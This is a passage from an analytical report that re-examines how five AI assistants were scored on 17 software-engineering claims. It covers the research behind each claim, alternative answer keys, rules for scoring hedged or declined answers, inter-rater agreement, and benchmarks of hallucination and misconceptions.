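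Better evidence for static typing comes from studies of individual bugs. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) describes two such studies, one of Python projects and one of JavaScript projects. In each, researchers added type annotations to code containing 400 known bugs and checked whether a type checker would have caught them. Both studies found that types could have caught at least 15% of the bugs. In a study of 40 Python bugs, three type checkers together caught 35% without added annotations. These studies show that static types can catch real mistakes, but not that typed projects end up with fewer bugs overall, since developers might test less carefully when they trust the checker, or make new kinds of mistake.

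In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects. Faults in configuration and build tools, which turn source code into a working program, made up 27%. Type errors made up 12%, and crashes while the program was running made up less than 1%. They conclude that static typing has reduced the older kinds of error but shifted problems to the tools. However, they compared their figures with older JavaScript studies that used different categories, and web development had changed in many other ways since those studies. Two of the projects also accounted for 72 of the 172 tool faults. The study compared the kinds of bugs, not how often bugs occur, so it can't show whether TypeScript projects have fewer bugs in total.

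In 2022, *To Type or Not to Type?* still described the evidence that TypeScript leads to better software than JavaScript as insufficient. Gemini's reply on this claim said that "studies on this topic have shown mixed results", which is a reasonable description of the research on static typing, but the answer key counts the reply as wrong.

### Code ownership

A file has strong ownership if one person, or a few, wrote most of it. The best-known study behind this claim, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird and colleagues, 2011), distinguishes major contributors from minor ones, who make less than 5% of the changes. Devanbu and colleagues say research strongly implicates minor contributors in errors, though Devanbu and Bird both worked on the 2011 study.

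Shrikanth and Menzies applied the 5% measure to open-source projects in two later studies and got conflicting results. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) examined about 28,000 source files in 46 projects, comparing each file's share of minor contributors with the number of bug fixes over its whole history. They accepted a belief only if the correlation exceeded 0.7, and ownership did not meet that threshold. The number of people who had changed a file correlated well with bug fixes.

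A year later, Shrikanth and Menzies (2020) found the reverse in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, which tested ten beliefs on 37 projects. This time they measured contributions before each release and counted bug fixes in the six months after it. The belief about ownership was one of only two with strong support across the projects, while the belief about the number of people had only sporadic support.

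The 2020 design is better because it measures the supposed cause before the effect. In the 2019 study, each bug fix was also a change to the file and could bring in another developer, so the counts of bug fixes and developers would tend to rise together anyway. But the 2020 study left out every release in which the correlation was not statistically significant, which makes the support look stronger. It also did not adjust the correlation for file size, although large files tend to attract both more contributors and more bugs. Both studies found bug fixes by searching for keywords, the method that had a 36% error rate in the GitHub data. Their keyword list was longer than the one used for the GitHub data and included words as general as "better" and "minor".

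The claim is harder to judge because the survey explained stronger ownership as "fewer people owning a module or file", which could refer to the number of people or to how they divide the work. On either reading, one of the two studies supports the claim and the other does not, so the five ambiguous replies were defensible here too.

### Code review and unit tests

Devanbu and colleagues call the benefit of code review perhaps one of the best-supported findings in the field, confirmed many times since Fagan's work at IBM in the 1970s, but they give no figure for its size. Fagan studied formal inspections, in which reviewers prepared separately and then met to go through the code. Most developers now review each other's changes online, often in a few minutes. The older results show that careful readers find defects, but a team can't use them to predict how many fewer defects its customers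 will see if it adopts the lighter kind of review.

There is much less evidence on the claim about unit tests, although all five assistants accepted it as well. The key cites only one work for it, by Janzen in 2005, and Devanbu and colleagues do not discuss it. Research on test-driven development mostly examines whether to write tests before the code, not whether more tests reduce defects. In the experiments by Santos and colleagues, for example, both groups wrote tests, and only the order differed. Shrikanth and colleagues mention a review by Fucci and colleagues that found no advantage in writing the tests first, but more tests could still mean fewer defects.

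It is also hard to tell from project histories whether testing reduces defects. Developers may write the most tests for the components that have caused the most trouble, which would make testing look harmful. Or they may test most where they already build most carefully, which would make testing look better than it is. Berger and colleagues also point out that when a developer fixes a bug in one commit and adds a test for it in another, a keyword search can count two bugs, which would make well-tested projects seem to have more defects than they do.

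### Grades for all 17 claims

An answer key with four grades fits this evidence better than one that counts "yes" as correct for every claim. In the table, "supported" means the evidence mostly favours the claim, and "contradicted" would mean it mostly goes against it. "Mixed" means studies disagree or give only weak support. "Untested" means neither Devanbu and colleagues nor the later studies described here report a result for the claim as worded.

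| Claim | Grade | Deciding source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviews improve quality | Supported | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | Many confirmations since the 1970s |
| Factors affecting quality vary between projects | Supported | Shrikanth and Menzies, 2020 | Most effects come and go between projects and releases |
| Project experience matters more than general experience | Supported | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | They call the evidence strong |
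| Fixing defects is riskier than adding features | Supported | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | They call the evidence "pretty strong" |
| Distributed teams produce code just as good as other teams | Supported | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | Little or no difference at Microsoft |
| Quality depends on the programming language | Mixed | Berger and colleagues, 2019 | Four of eleven links survive, and they are small |
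| Statically typed languages tend to have fewer bugs | Mixed | Berger and colleagues, 2019 | Static languages are at both extremes |
| Stronger code ownership leads to better quality | Mixed | Shrikanth and Menzies, 2020 | Reverses their own 2019 result |
| More experienced programmers produce fewer defects | Mixed | Shrikanth and colleagues, 2021 | Years of experience made no overall difference |
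| More complex code has more defects | Mixed | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | Complexity measures mostly track size |
| Static analysis tools reduce the defects users find | Mixed | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | Results are inconsistent |
| Coding standards improve quality | Mixed | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | One case study, with scant evidence of benefit |
| Asserts improve quality | Untested | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | They found little research |
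| Components with more unit tests have fewer customer-found defects | Untested | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | They cite one work but report no result |
| Merge commits are buggier than other commits | Untested | Devanbu and colleagues, 2016 | Added without known results |
| Well commented code has fewer defects | Untested | Brown and Cusati, 2024 | They cite one 1988 work but report no result |
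| Debugging tools are more efficient than print statements | Untested | Brown and Cusati, 2024 | No source beside the claim |

Research supports five of the 17 claims, is mixed on seven and has not tested the other five. It contradicts none, though the claim about experienced programmers comes closest. Besides their own data, Shrikanth and colleagues mention a 2017 study in which years of experience predicted neither productivity nor quality well, and a 2014 study that found a link between experience and performance in a programmer's first few years.

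The 2020 study of ten beliefs supports the claim that the factors vary between projects. Only 24% of the projects ever showed support for all ten, and they did so in only 10% to 36% of their releases. A large effect in one release could disappear in the next.

Some of these grades are less secure than others. Devanbu and colleagues are the deciding source for ten of the 17, but they discuss the evidence in only a few paragraphs of a 2016 paper about opinions. They also helped to write some of the studies they call strong. They say that fixing defects is risky, but not that it is riskier than adding new features. Brown and Cusati add that bug fixes made on Fridays in two large projects were more likely to introduce new bugs, but that compares days of the week, not fixes with new features. The "untested" grades are the most likely to change, because the key cites related work for several of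 those claims and a wider search might well find more.

### What a different key does to the scores

The simplest correction is to rescore only the claim about static typing. All five assistants gave ambiguous replies to it, which were marked wrong but would be right if the evidence is mixed. Each assistant would then gain one point out of 17, and their order would stay the same.

Using the full set of grades makes a much bigger difference. The last column of the table leaves out the five untested claims. It counts "yes" as correct for the five supported claims and an ambiguous reply as correct for the seven mixed ones. The last two rows show what an assistant would score by always giving the same answer.

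| Assistant | Original key (17 claims) | Static typing regraded (17 claims) | Four-grade key (12 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53% | 59% | 42% |
| Copilot | 53% | 59% | 33% |
| Gemini | 59% | 65% | 42% |
| Blackbox AI | 76% | 82% | 58% |
| Claude | 76% | 82% | 67% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 94% | 42% |
| Always ambiguous | 0% | 6% | 58% |

All five scores are lower than the original ones, mainly because every assistant gave a plain "yes" on coding standards, static analysis and complex code. Claude and Blackbox AI still score highest, but an assistant that never took a position would tie with Blackbox AI and beat the other three. The exact percentages mean little with only 12 claims. Counting complex code as supported, for example, would raise every score by about eight points.

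Hedging never earns credit under the original key, but it does under this one, so an assistant that hedges out of habit scores as well as one that hedges because the research is divided.

### Popular opinion as a guide to the answers

The assistants' answers agree more closely with developers' opinions than with these grades. The eight claims with a mean rating of 3.77 or higher in the Microsoft survey received 38 of a possible 40 yes answers, while the eight with lower ratings received 12 of 40. This comparison is calculated from the two published tables; Brown and Cusati do not report it.

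Sorting the claims by evidence makes far less difference to how often the assistants answered yes. They did so 68% of the time for supported claims, 63% for mixed ones and 60% for untested ones. They answered yes about coding standards as often as about code review, although the research on coding standards consists of one discouraging case study and code review has decades of research behind it.

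That suggests the assistants were repeating popular opinion, but it doesn't prove it. The cut-off of 3.77 was chosen after seeing the answers. Static typing and code ownership fall just below it and received no yes answers, but a difference of 0.02 in the mean rating is too small to explain that. An assistant that copied developers would also say yes more often to claims they rated higher, yet the three lowest-rated claims received nine of 15 possible yes answers, while the five rated between 3.40 and 3.75 received only three of 25.

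Developers' opinions and assistants' answers may also have a common source, since both developers and language models learn from textbooks and tutorials that recommend code review, unit tests and coding standards. The ratings come from one company in 2016, so they are only a rough measure of the opinions in an assistant's training data.

### The case for the original key

The key that Brown and Cusati used is a good starting point. They took 16 of the claims from a published list, so they could not choose questions that favored or disadvantaged a particular assistant. Other researchers can reuse the list, and because developers had already rated the claims, researchers can compare each answer with human opinion. Reviewing the evidence afresh for every claim takes much longer, and two careful reviewers might still disagree on several grades.

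Brown and Cusati also call their evaluation preliminary. They were looking for broad patterns, and the first one they report, that the assistants accepted most claims but often hedged, does not depend on which answers were correct. They put their prompts and the assistants' replies in a public repository, so anyone can score the same 85 answers against a different answer key.

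## Scoring ambiguous and noncommittal answers

Of the five assistants' 85 replies, 22 took no clear position. Neither the original key nor the four-grade key accounts for why an assistant hedged. A developer can use a reply that reports a real disagreement among researchers, but can do little with a hedge that the assistant would have given to any question.

### Four reasons for not taking a position

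When the evidence is mixed, a noncommittal reply is correct, provided it says that the studies disagree. Gemini's reply on static typing did this and deserves full credit.

A claim may be vague, like the one about code ownership, which has two possible meanings. An assistant earns credit by pointing this out and answering both versions, or by asking which one the developer means. An assistant that answers "it depends" earns credit only if it says what the answer depends on.

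An answer of "I don't know" shows no knowledge, but it should be penalized less than a wrong answer because the developer can look elsewhere. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about named entities, recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer also explains how to find reliable information. Such a response should score slightly higher than a bare refusal.

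Finally, the model's maker may have trained it to hedge. Such a reply should get no credit, since the wording would be the same whatever the evidence. Training can also discourage hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. It also says that models have no mechanism for estimating whether they lack knowledge or the question itself is uncertain. If so, asking an assistant why it hedged will not establish the reason.

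An assistant that hedges out of habit should do so as often on settled claims as on disputed ones. The five assistants gave ambiguous replies in 3 of 25 cases on claims that research supports (12%), 12 of 35 on claims with mixed evidence (34%) and 7 of 25 on untested claims (28%), so their hedging matched the evidence to some extent. But ten of the 12 ambiguous replies on mixed claims concern static typing and code ownership, and the other two concern experienced programmers. No assistant hedged on coding standards, static analysis tools or complex code, where the evidence is also mixed. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the assistants knew the research.

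### How two people read the same replies

When Brown and Cusati separately labelled the 85 replies, they agreed on 59. Of the other 26, they split between "ambiguous" and "yes" on 12 and between "ambiguous" and "no" on ten. They explain that replies often began positively but ended vaguely, so the label depended on which part a rater gave more weight.

Agreement on 59 of 85 replies is 69%, which sounds respectable. But when one label is very common, two people who barely read the replies will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

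κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters sort 20 replies, and each calls 12 of them "yes" and 8 "ambiguous". They agree on 14 replies, so pₒ is 0.70. By chance, both would say "yes" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and "ambiguous" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38, which means the raters achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

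For the 85 replies, kappa was 0.398, and the implied rate of agreement by chance was about 49%. On the scale that most researchers use, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.398 is at the top of the "fair" band. The same two people agreed much more closely on the 40 replies about the assistants' own practices, where kappa was 0.780, or "substantial" agreement. Few of those replies were ambiguous. It is also easier to answer plainly whether a chat product can run a debugger than whether comments reduce defects.

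Another pair of raters might have settled the 26 disagreements differently. For the 12 replies disputed between "ambiguous" and "yes", labeling them all "yes" instead of "ambiguous" would raise the assistants' average accuracy, which was 64% as scored, by 14 percentage points in total. One reply changes a single assistant's accuracy by about six points. The ten replies disputed between "ambiguous" and "no" don't affect accuracy, because both labels count as wrong, but they would affect scores under any rule that treats hedging as better than a wrong answer.

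### Four scoring rules for the 17 claims

Let Y, N and A be the number of yes, no and ambiguous replies from one assistant. In the original key, yes is always correct, which allows four simple scores:

- **Ambiguous counts as wrong:** Y / 17. This is the accuracy that Brown and Cusati report.
- **Half credit:** (Y + A/2) / 17.
- **Selective accuracy:** Y / (Y + N), the share of correct answers among those that took a position. Coverage, (Y + N) / 17, shows how many did.
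- **One point off per wrong answer:** (Y − N) / 17, also called the net score.

| Assistant | Yes / no / ambiguous | Ambiguous counts as wrong | Half credit | Selective accuracy (coverage) | One point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9 / 3 / 5 | 53% | 68% | 75% (71%) | 35% |
| Copilot | 9 / 4 / 4 | 53% | 65% | 69% (76%) | 29% |
| Gemini | 10 / 2 / 5 | 59% | 74% | 83% (71%) | 47% |
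| Blackbox AI | 13 / 0 / 4 | 76% | 88% | 100% (76%) | 76% |
| Claude | 13 / 0 / 4 | 76% | 88% | 100% (76%) | 76% |

The assistants' ranking hardly changes across the four scoring rules. Blackbox AI and Claude come first under all of them because they gave the most yes answers and never said no. ChatGPT and Copilot tie under the first rule, and ChatGPT is ahead under the other three because Copilot rejected one more claim outright. The gaps vary much more. Copilot trails the two leaders by 24 points under the first two rules, 31 in selective accuracy and 47 in net score.

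Half credit and the one-point penalty always produce the same ranking. Because Y, N and A add up to 17, the half-credit score equals (1 + net score) / 2. For ChatGPT, that is (1 + 0.353) / 2 ≈ 0.68. Only the scale differs, so an assistant that never takes a position scores 50% with half credit and zero with the one-point penalty.

Selective accuracy is misleading without coverage. The 100% for Blackbox AI and Claude means only that neither said no on a test where no was never correct. An assistant that said yes to the claim about code review and hedged on the other 16 would also have scored 100%, with a coverage of 6%.

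The rules also differ in when they make it worthwhile to guess. Suppose an assistant has a chance p of being right about a claim. If ambiguous replies count as wrong, a guess pays whenever p is above zero. Under half credit or the one-point penalty, it pays only when p is above 50%. To raise its selective accuracy, an assistant needs a p higher than its current score. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and hedging costs nothing, the expected gain from a guess is p − k(1 − p), which is positive when

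p > k / (1 + k)

A tester can choose the penalty for wrong answers to suit the decision. With k = 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, which might suit a team deciding whether to buy an expensive tool.

### Common benchmarks reward guessing

Most tests of language models use the first of these rules, right-or-wrong grading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best strategy under this rule, because declining always scores zero, while an answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero. Among the tests they reviewed from the most popular leaderboards, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that give none, including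 the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench.

A scoring rule affects a model only if developers train or select models with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training a model with rewards for right answers and no penalty for guessing often makes its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and leads it to give more incorrect answers on other kinds of problem. Their study of training is more direct evidence than a survey of benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in any particular product comes from such rewards.

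Right-or-wrong scoring treats a wrong answer the same as a declined one, so it can give very different models the same score. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description for 38.8% of the entities they were asked about. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and almost never declined. If each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, Llama scores about +9 per 100 entities and Gemma about −20. Models can also decline too often. In the same test, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

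### Guessing and declining in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the most current measurements. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including software engineering. The models answer without search tools and are instructed that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

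The main score is the net score, which runs from −100 to 100. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than declines. It leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, but only 10 of the 70 answers it gave were wrong, or 14%.

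Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the results page for its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* together give enough figures to compare four models as of October 2026. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published figures using the formula net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy). Selective accuracy is also calculated and excludes partly correct answers.

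| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 76% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 79% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 93% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 96% | 4% | 46 |

The ranking here depends on the scoring rule. Selective accuracy exactly reverses the order given by accuracy, and the net score puts Gemini 4 Carbon first. This did not happen with the 2024 assistants, because the two that gave the most correct answers also gave the fewest wrong ones. If current assistants differ as much on claims about software development as they do on these facts, the scoring rule would matter far more in a rerun of the 17 questions than it did in the original study.

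The tendency to guess also changes between releases. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the rate from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older question set. In October, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% on the revised set. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. All figures are for maximum effort.

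A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In a September snapshot, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score, also zero, would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer instead of a whole point. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25, while one that always declined would still score zero.

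Artificial Analysis reports a separate net score for software engineering, broken down by programming language, but it publishes the hallucination rate only for the test as a whole. The firm released a tenth of the original questions, and anyone could use them to calculate a hallucination rate for software engineering, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this sample is too small for reliable results in a single domain.

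The questions are also quite different from the 17 claims. One asks which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first allowed a certain function to accept an empty list. Another asks which type of error JavaScript raises after a particular command. Each has one short, exact answer, and the firm removed or rewrote questions that could have several. The test doesn't require a model to recognise mixed evidence, so a model that declines such questions when it should may still misjudge how far research supports code ownership.

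Artificial Analysis now also counts declining to answer in its overall ranking of models. In the October 2026 version, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination another 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Forced choice and a "mixed evidence" option

The simplest way to eliminate ambiguous replies is to tell the assistant to answer only yes or no. But an assistant with good reason to hedge must then misstate the evidence, and the tester cannot tell whether it knows the answer or is guessing.

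We can't know from the original answers what the assistants would have said under this rule. The scores would have stayed the same if every ambiguous reply had become a no. If every one had become a yes, ChatGPT would have scored 82%, Copilot 76%, Gemini 88%, and Blackbox AI and Claude 100%. These ranges overlap, so Gemini could have finished ahead of both leaders if its ambiguous replies had become yes answers and theirs had become no answers.

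A tester can instead offer more choices, such as "research supports this", "research contradicts this", "the evidence is mixed" and "I don't know". This distinguishes hedging because the evidence is mixed from hedging because the assistant doesn't know, and it allows "mixed" to be marked correct for a claim about static typing. But the tester then has to base the answer key on a review of the research on every claim, and an assistant that hedges out of habit can use the new options to avoid committing to an answer. To address the habitual hedging, the tester can also ask for a reason and give credit for "mixed" only if the reply describes the actual disagreement.

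The test must also contain enough claims with a clear answer to show whether a model declines too often. In one test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), declining was the right response to all 100 questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Another test, with 50 items, included questions that the models could answer. When told to decline if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no wrong answers on this test, but both also declined 10% of the answerable items. This figure may be different for newer models.

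Rewording the question provides another check. For its Decision Index, a ranking based partly on multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis tests whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. Applying this check to the 17 claims would reveal replies that depend on the phrasing, but not an assistant that hedges on every version.

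### Stated probabilities and the Brier rule

An assistant could also state how likely it thinks a claim is to be true. The Brier rule scores such a number by its squared distance from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the key counts the claim as true and 0 if it counts it as false. Lower scores are better. For example, if an assistant gives a 70% probability that code review improves quality, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the key counts the claim as true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the key counts it as false. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 in either case.

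Under this rule, neither bluffing nor hedging improves an assistant's expected score. The table shows the expected scores for three possible answers from an assistant whose evidence justifies 70% confidence, meaning it would be right on seven out of ten such claims.

| Stated probability | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 | 0.21 |
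| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |

A model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its actual confidence, whatever that level is. Damani and colleagues used this property in training. After reasoning, their models gave an answer and a confidence figure, and the reward combined a point for correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. The models became more accurate, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

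The rule works less well for claims with mixed evidence, because they have no outcome to compare the assistant's probability with. A tester could set o to 0.5 for these claims, but then an assistant could get a perfect score on them by always answering 50%, without knowing anything about the research. It is better to ask for the probability that each of the four verdicts fits the research, so that an assistant can answer that it is 90% sure the evidence is mixed.

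Asking assistants for probabilities also has practical problems. Seventeen claims are too few to show whether the claims an assistant rates as 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. The 2024 assistants might have refused to give a number, since most would not choose a point on the five-point scale.

### Grading by a second model

A test with thousands of replies is too large for people to label, so testers increasingly use another language model to do it. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared several models' grades with human grades and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched best. They don't say how close the match was.

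The grading model follows written instructions with examples, one of which covers hedging. The example question asks which philosopher first proposed a certain thought experiment, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply states that the model does not know, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions classify this reply as not attempted, even though it includes the correct name.

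Brown and Cusati's raters could have used a rule as specific as this, such as counting a reply as yes if it says the claim is usually true, whatever warnings follow. On well commented code, this rule would change Blackbox AI's ambiguous reply to a yes and Claude's more weakly worded yes to an ambiguous reply. With no other changes, Blackbox AI would score 82% and Claude 71%, breaking the tie for first place.

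Written instructions can contain mistakes too. Under the instructions for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the answer is 28 million. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that grading models sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Replies about software practices tend to be long and seldom contain a single number or name that a grader could check.

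People therefore need to check the grading model on the same kind of reply that it will grade. Two people can label about a hundred replies using written rules, calculate their kappa, settle their disagreements, and then compare the model's labels with the agreed ones. If their kappa is only 0.4, they need to improve the rules before they use a model, because a close match with unreliable labels proves very little. Once the labels are reliable, the model can grade many replies to the same question at almost no cost. A tester could then ask each assistant about static typing fifty times and see whether it always hedges or only sometimes.

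## Tests that include false statements

The right answer to all 17 claims was "yes", so no scoring rule could distinguish an assistant that knew the research from one that agreed with whatever it read. A tester has to include false statements to tell the two apart. One study used only supposed misconceptions about security and privacy. Another took definitions from a software engineering standard and paired each correct one with an altered version.

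### How agreement passes for knowledge

Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. Researchers call this acquiescence or agreement bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size. The opposite tendency, to disagree whatever the content, is called rejection bias.

A little algebra shows why a test needs both kinds of statement. Suppose an assistant knows the answers to a share k of the questions. On the rest it has no idea, and it says yes with probability b. Its true acceptance rate (the share of correct statements it accepts) and its true rejection rate (the share of false statements it rejects) are then, on average:

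true acceptance rate = k + (1 − k)b

true rejection rate = k + (1 − k)(1 − b)

A test on which "yes" is always right measures only how often an assistant accepts true claims. Blackbox AI and Claude 3 Haiku each scored 76% on such a test. An assistant could get that score by recognizing 76% of the claims as true and never guessing yes, by recognizing 52% and guessing yes on half of the rest, or by recognizing none and guessing yes on 76%. A test on which "no" is always right measures only how often an assistant rejects false claims, so one that rejects every claim gets a perfect score.

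Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, and in that mean the guessing term cancels out:

balanced accuracy = [k + (1 − k)b + k + (1 − k)(1 − b)] / 2 = (1 + k) / 2

An assistant with no knowledge of the subject scores 50% whether it always agrees, always objects or guesses at random. For real models, questions don't fall neatly into known and unknown, so k is only a rough measure of knowledge.

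Models may lean towards "no" when asked yes-or-no questions, so testers can't assume that they tend to agree, as people do, and correct for that. Braun gave five models, including GPT-4o, passages from legal documents and varied the wording of the questions. The neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void", while another version asked only whether the clause was valid. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the second option, the equivalent of "no", 37% of the time in the neutral version, but answered "no" 63% of the time to the yes-or-no question. The other four models also shifted towards "no".

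Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", even where it signals agreement. The evidence comes from a version that asked whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant "valid". But Braun compares the number of "no" answers in that version with the number of times the model had chosen "void", although the equivalent answer is "valid". All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". In English, both wordings therefore pushed the models towards rejecting the statement, which looks more like rejection bias. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, and results may differ for questions about software.

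### 122 misconceptions about security and privacy

Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, built a test on which "no" was always the right answer. They collected about 400 papers on what ordinary people believe about 14 security and privacy topics, extracted more than 500 misconceptions, and removed duplicates to leave 122. Two examples are that websites with an encrypted connection (HTTPS) are trustworthy and that every transaction on a blockchain is anonymous. Most of the misconceptions are beliefs of the general public, and few concern how to build software, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how accurately AI assistants answer developers' claims.

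The researchers asked ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and Google's Bard about each misconception. Each prompt consisted of "I've heard of this claim", the misconception, and "Is it true?" Two of the researchers labelled every reply. The table gives the five labels and the results from asking each question once.

| Label | Meaning | ChatGPT | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate (correct) | Points out that the claim is false or inaccurate | 70.5% | 72.1% |
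| Support (error) | Affirms the claim | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| Partially support | Confirms it to a limited degree and mentions no faults | 3.3% | 0% |
| Noncommittal | Takes no definite position or admits not knowing | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Unrelated | Does not address the claim | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Bard refuted about the same number of misconceptions, but ChatGPT often hedged where Bard gave a wrong answer. Their average error rate was 21.3%.

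A few replies were hard to label because they opened with agreement but later contradicted it. Asked whether people have an absolute right to be forgotten under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, ChatGPT began with "Yes, it is true" and later explained that the right is not absolute. The researchers judged such replies by their whole content and marked them as correct, although a hurried reader might have come away with the wrong answer.

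Chen and colleagues then asked each question four more times and, in a separate experiment, asked four paraphrases of it. The average error rate across the two experiments rose to 32.6%.

Much of that rise comes from the scoring rule. A misconception now counted as an error if any of five answers supported it, and as correct only if all five refuted it. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues give the example of the claim that a VPN, which encrypts a device's internet traffic, would stop hackers from getting into the device. One assistant refuted it three times and supported it twice, which counted as an error. The five answers also included the original one, so the error rate could not fall. If a model supported each misconception in a random 5% of its answers, one round of questions would give an error rate of 5%, while five rounds under this rule would give 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

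The comparison between repeats and paraphrases is fairer, because both used five answers and the same rule.

| | ChatGPT, repeated | ChatGPT, paraphrased | Bard, repeated | Bard, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers refute | 58.2% | 45.9% | 63.9% | 47.5% |
| At least one answer supports | 27.0% | 33.6% | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| All five answers get the same label | 70.5% | 54.9% | 85.2% | 55.7% |

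Bard changed its position on 15% of the misconceptions when the wording stayed the same and on 44% when it varied. The researchers picked the paraphrases by hand to preserve the full meaning, so a user's wording could affect whether Bard confirmed a myth or corrected it.

Both products did badly on law and regulation. ChatGPT supported 43% of the misconceptions in this group when asked once and 50% when asked repeatedly, and Bard supported 43% when asked repeatedly. Chen and colleagues suspect that legal terms were the cause. For example, one item states that consent under the GDPR must be "explicit". The law generally requires "unambiguous" consent, and requires "explicit" consent only in special cases, but both models confused the two terms. The group has only 14 items, so each one changes the result by about seven percentage points.

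### Whether the misconceptions are all false

Several of the examples that Chen and colleagues print are false only on a strict reading, though none is plainly true. One states that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, are treated "exactly like any other personal data" under the GDPR. The law does generally count such data as personal, but it gives some relief to organisations that pseudonymise. An assistant that answered "yes, they are still personal data" would have been marked wrong despite giving the more important half of the answer. Another item describes blockchain records as unchangeable. Engineers design them to be unchangeable, and the objection is that someone could alter them in unusual circumstances. A further item concerns whether the government needs a warrant to see what someone did in a browser's private mode, which depends on the country and on who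 holds the records.

Many of the other items contain a word like "always", "every" or "absolute". Statements with those words are often false on true-or-false exams, so a model could reject such a claim without knowing the subject. The prompt may also have been a hint that the claims were false, since people often say "I've heard this claim" about things they doubt.

Because the study included no true statements, the products' errors are better evidence than their correct answers. ChatGPT was wrong whenever it confirmed a plainly false claim, whatever its general leanings, but its refutations may reflect either relevant knowledge or just a tendency to object. The results also can't show how often either product would have rejected good advice.

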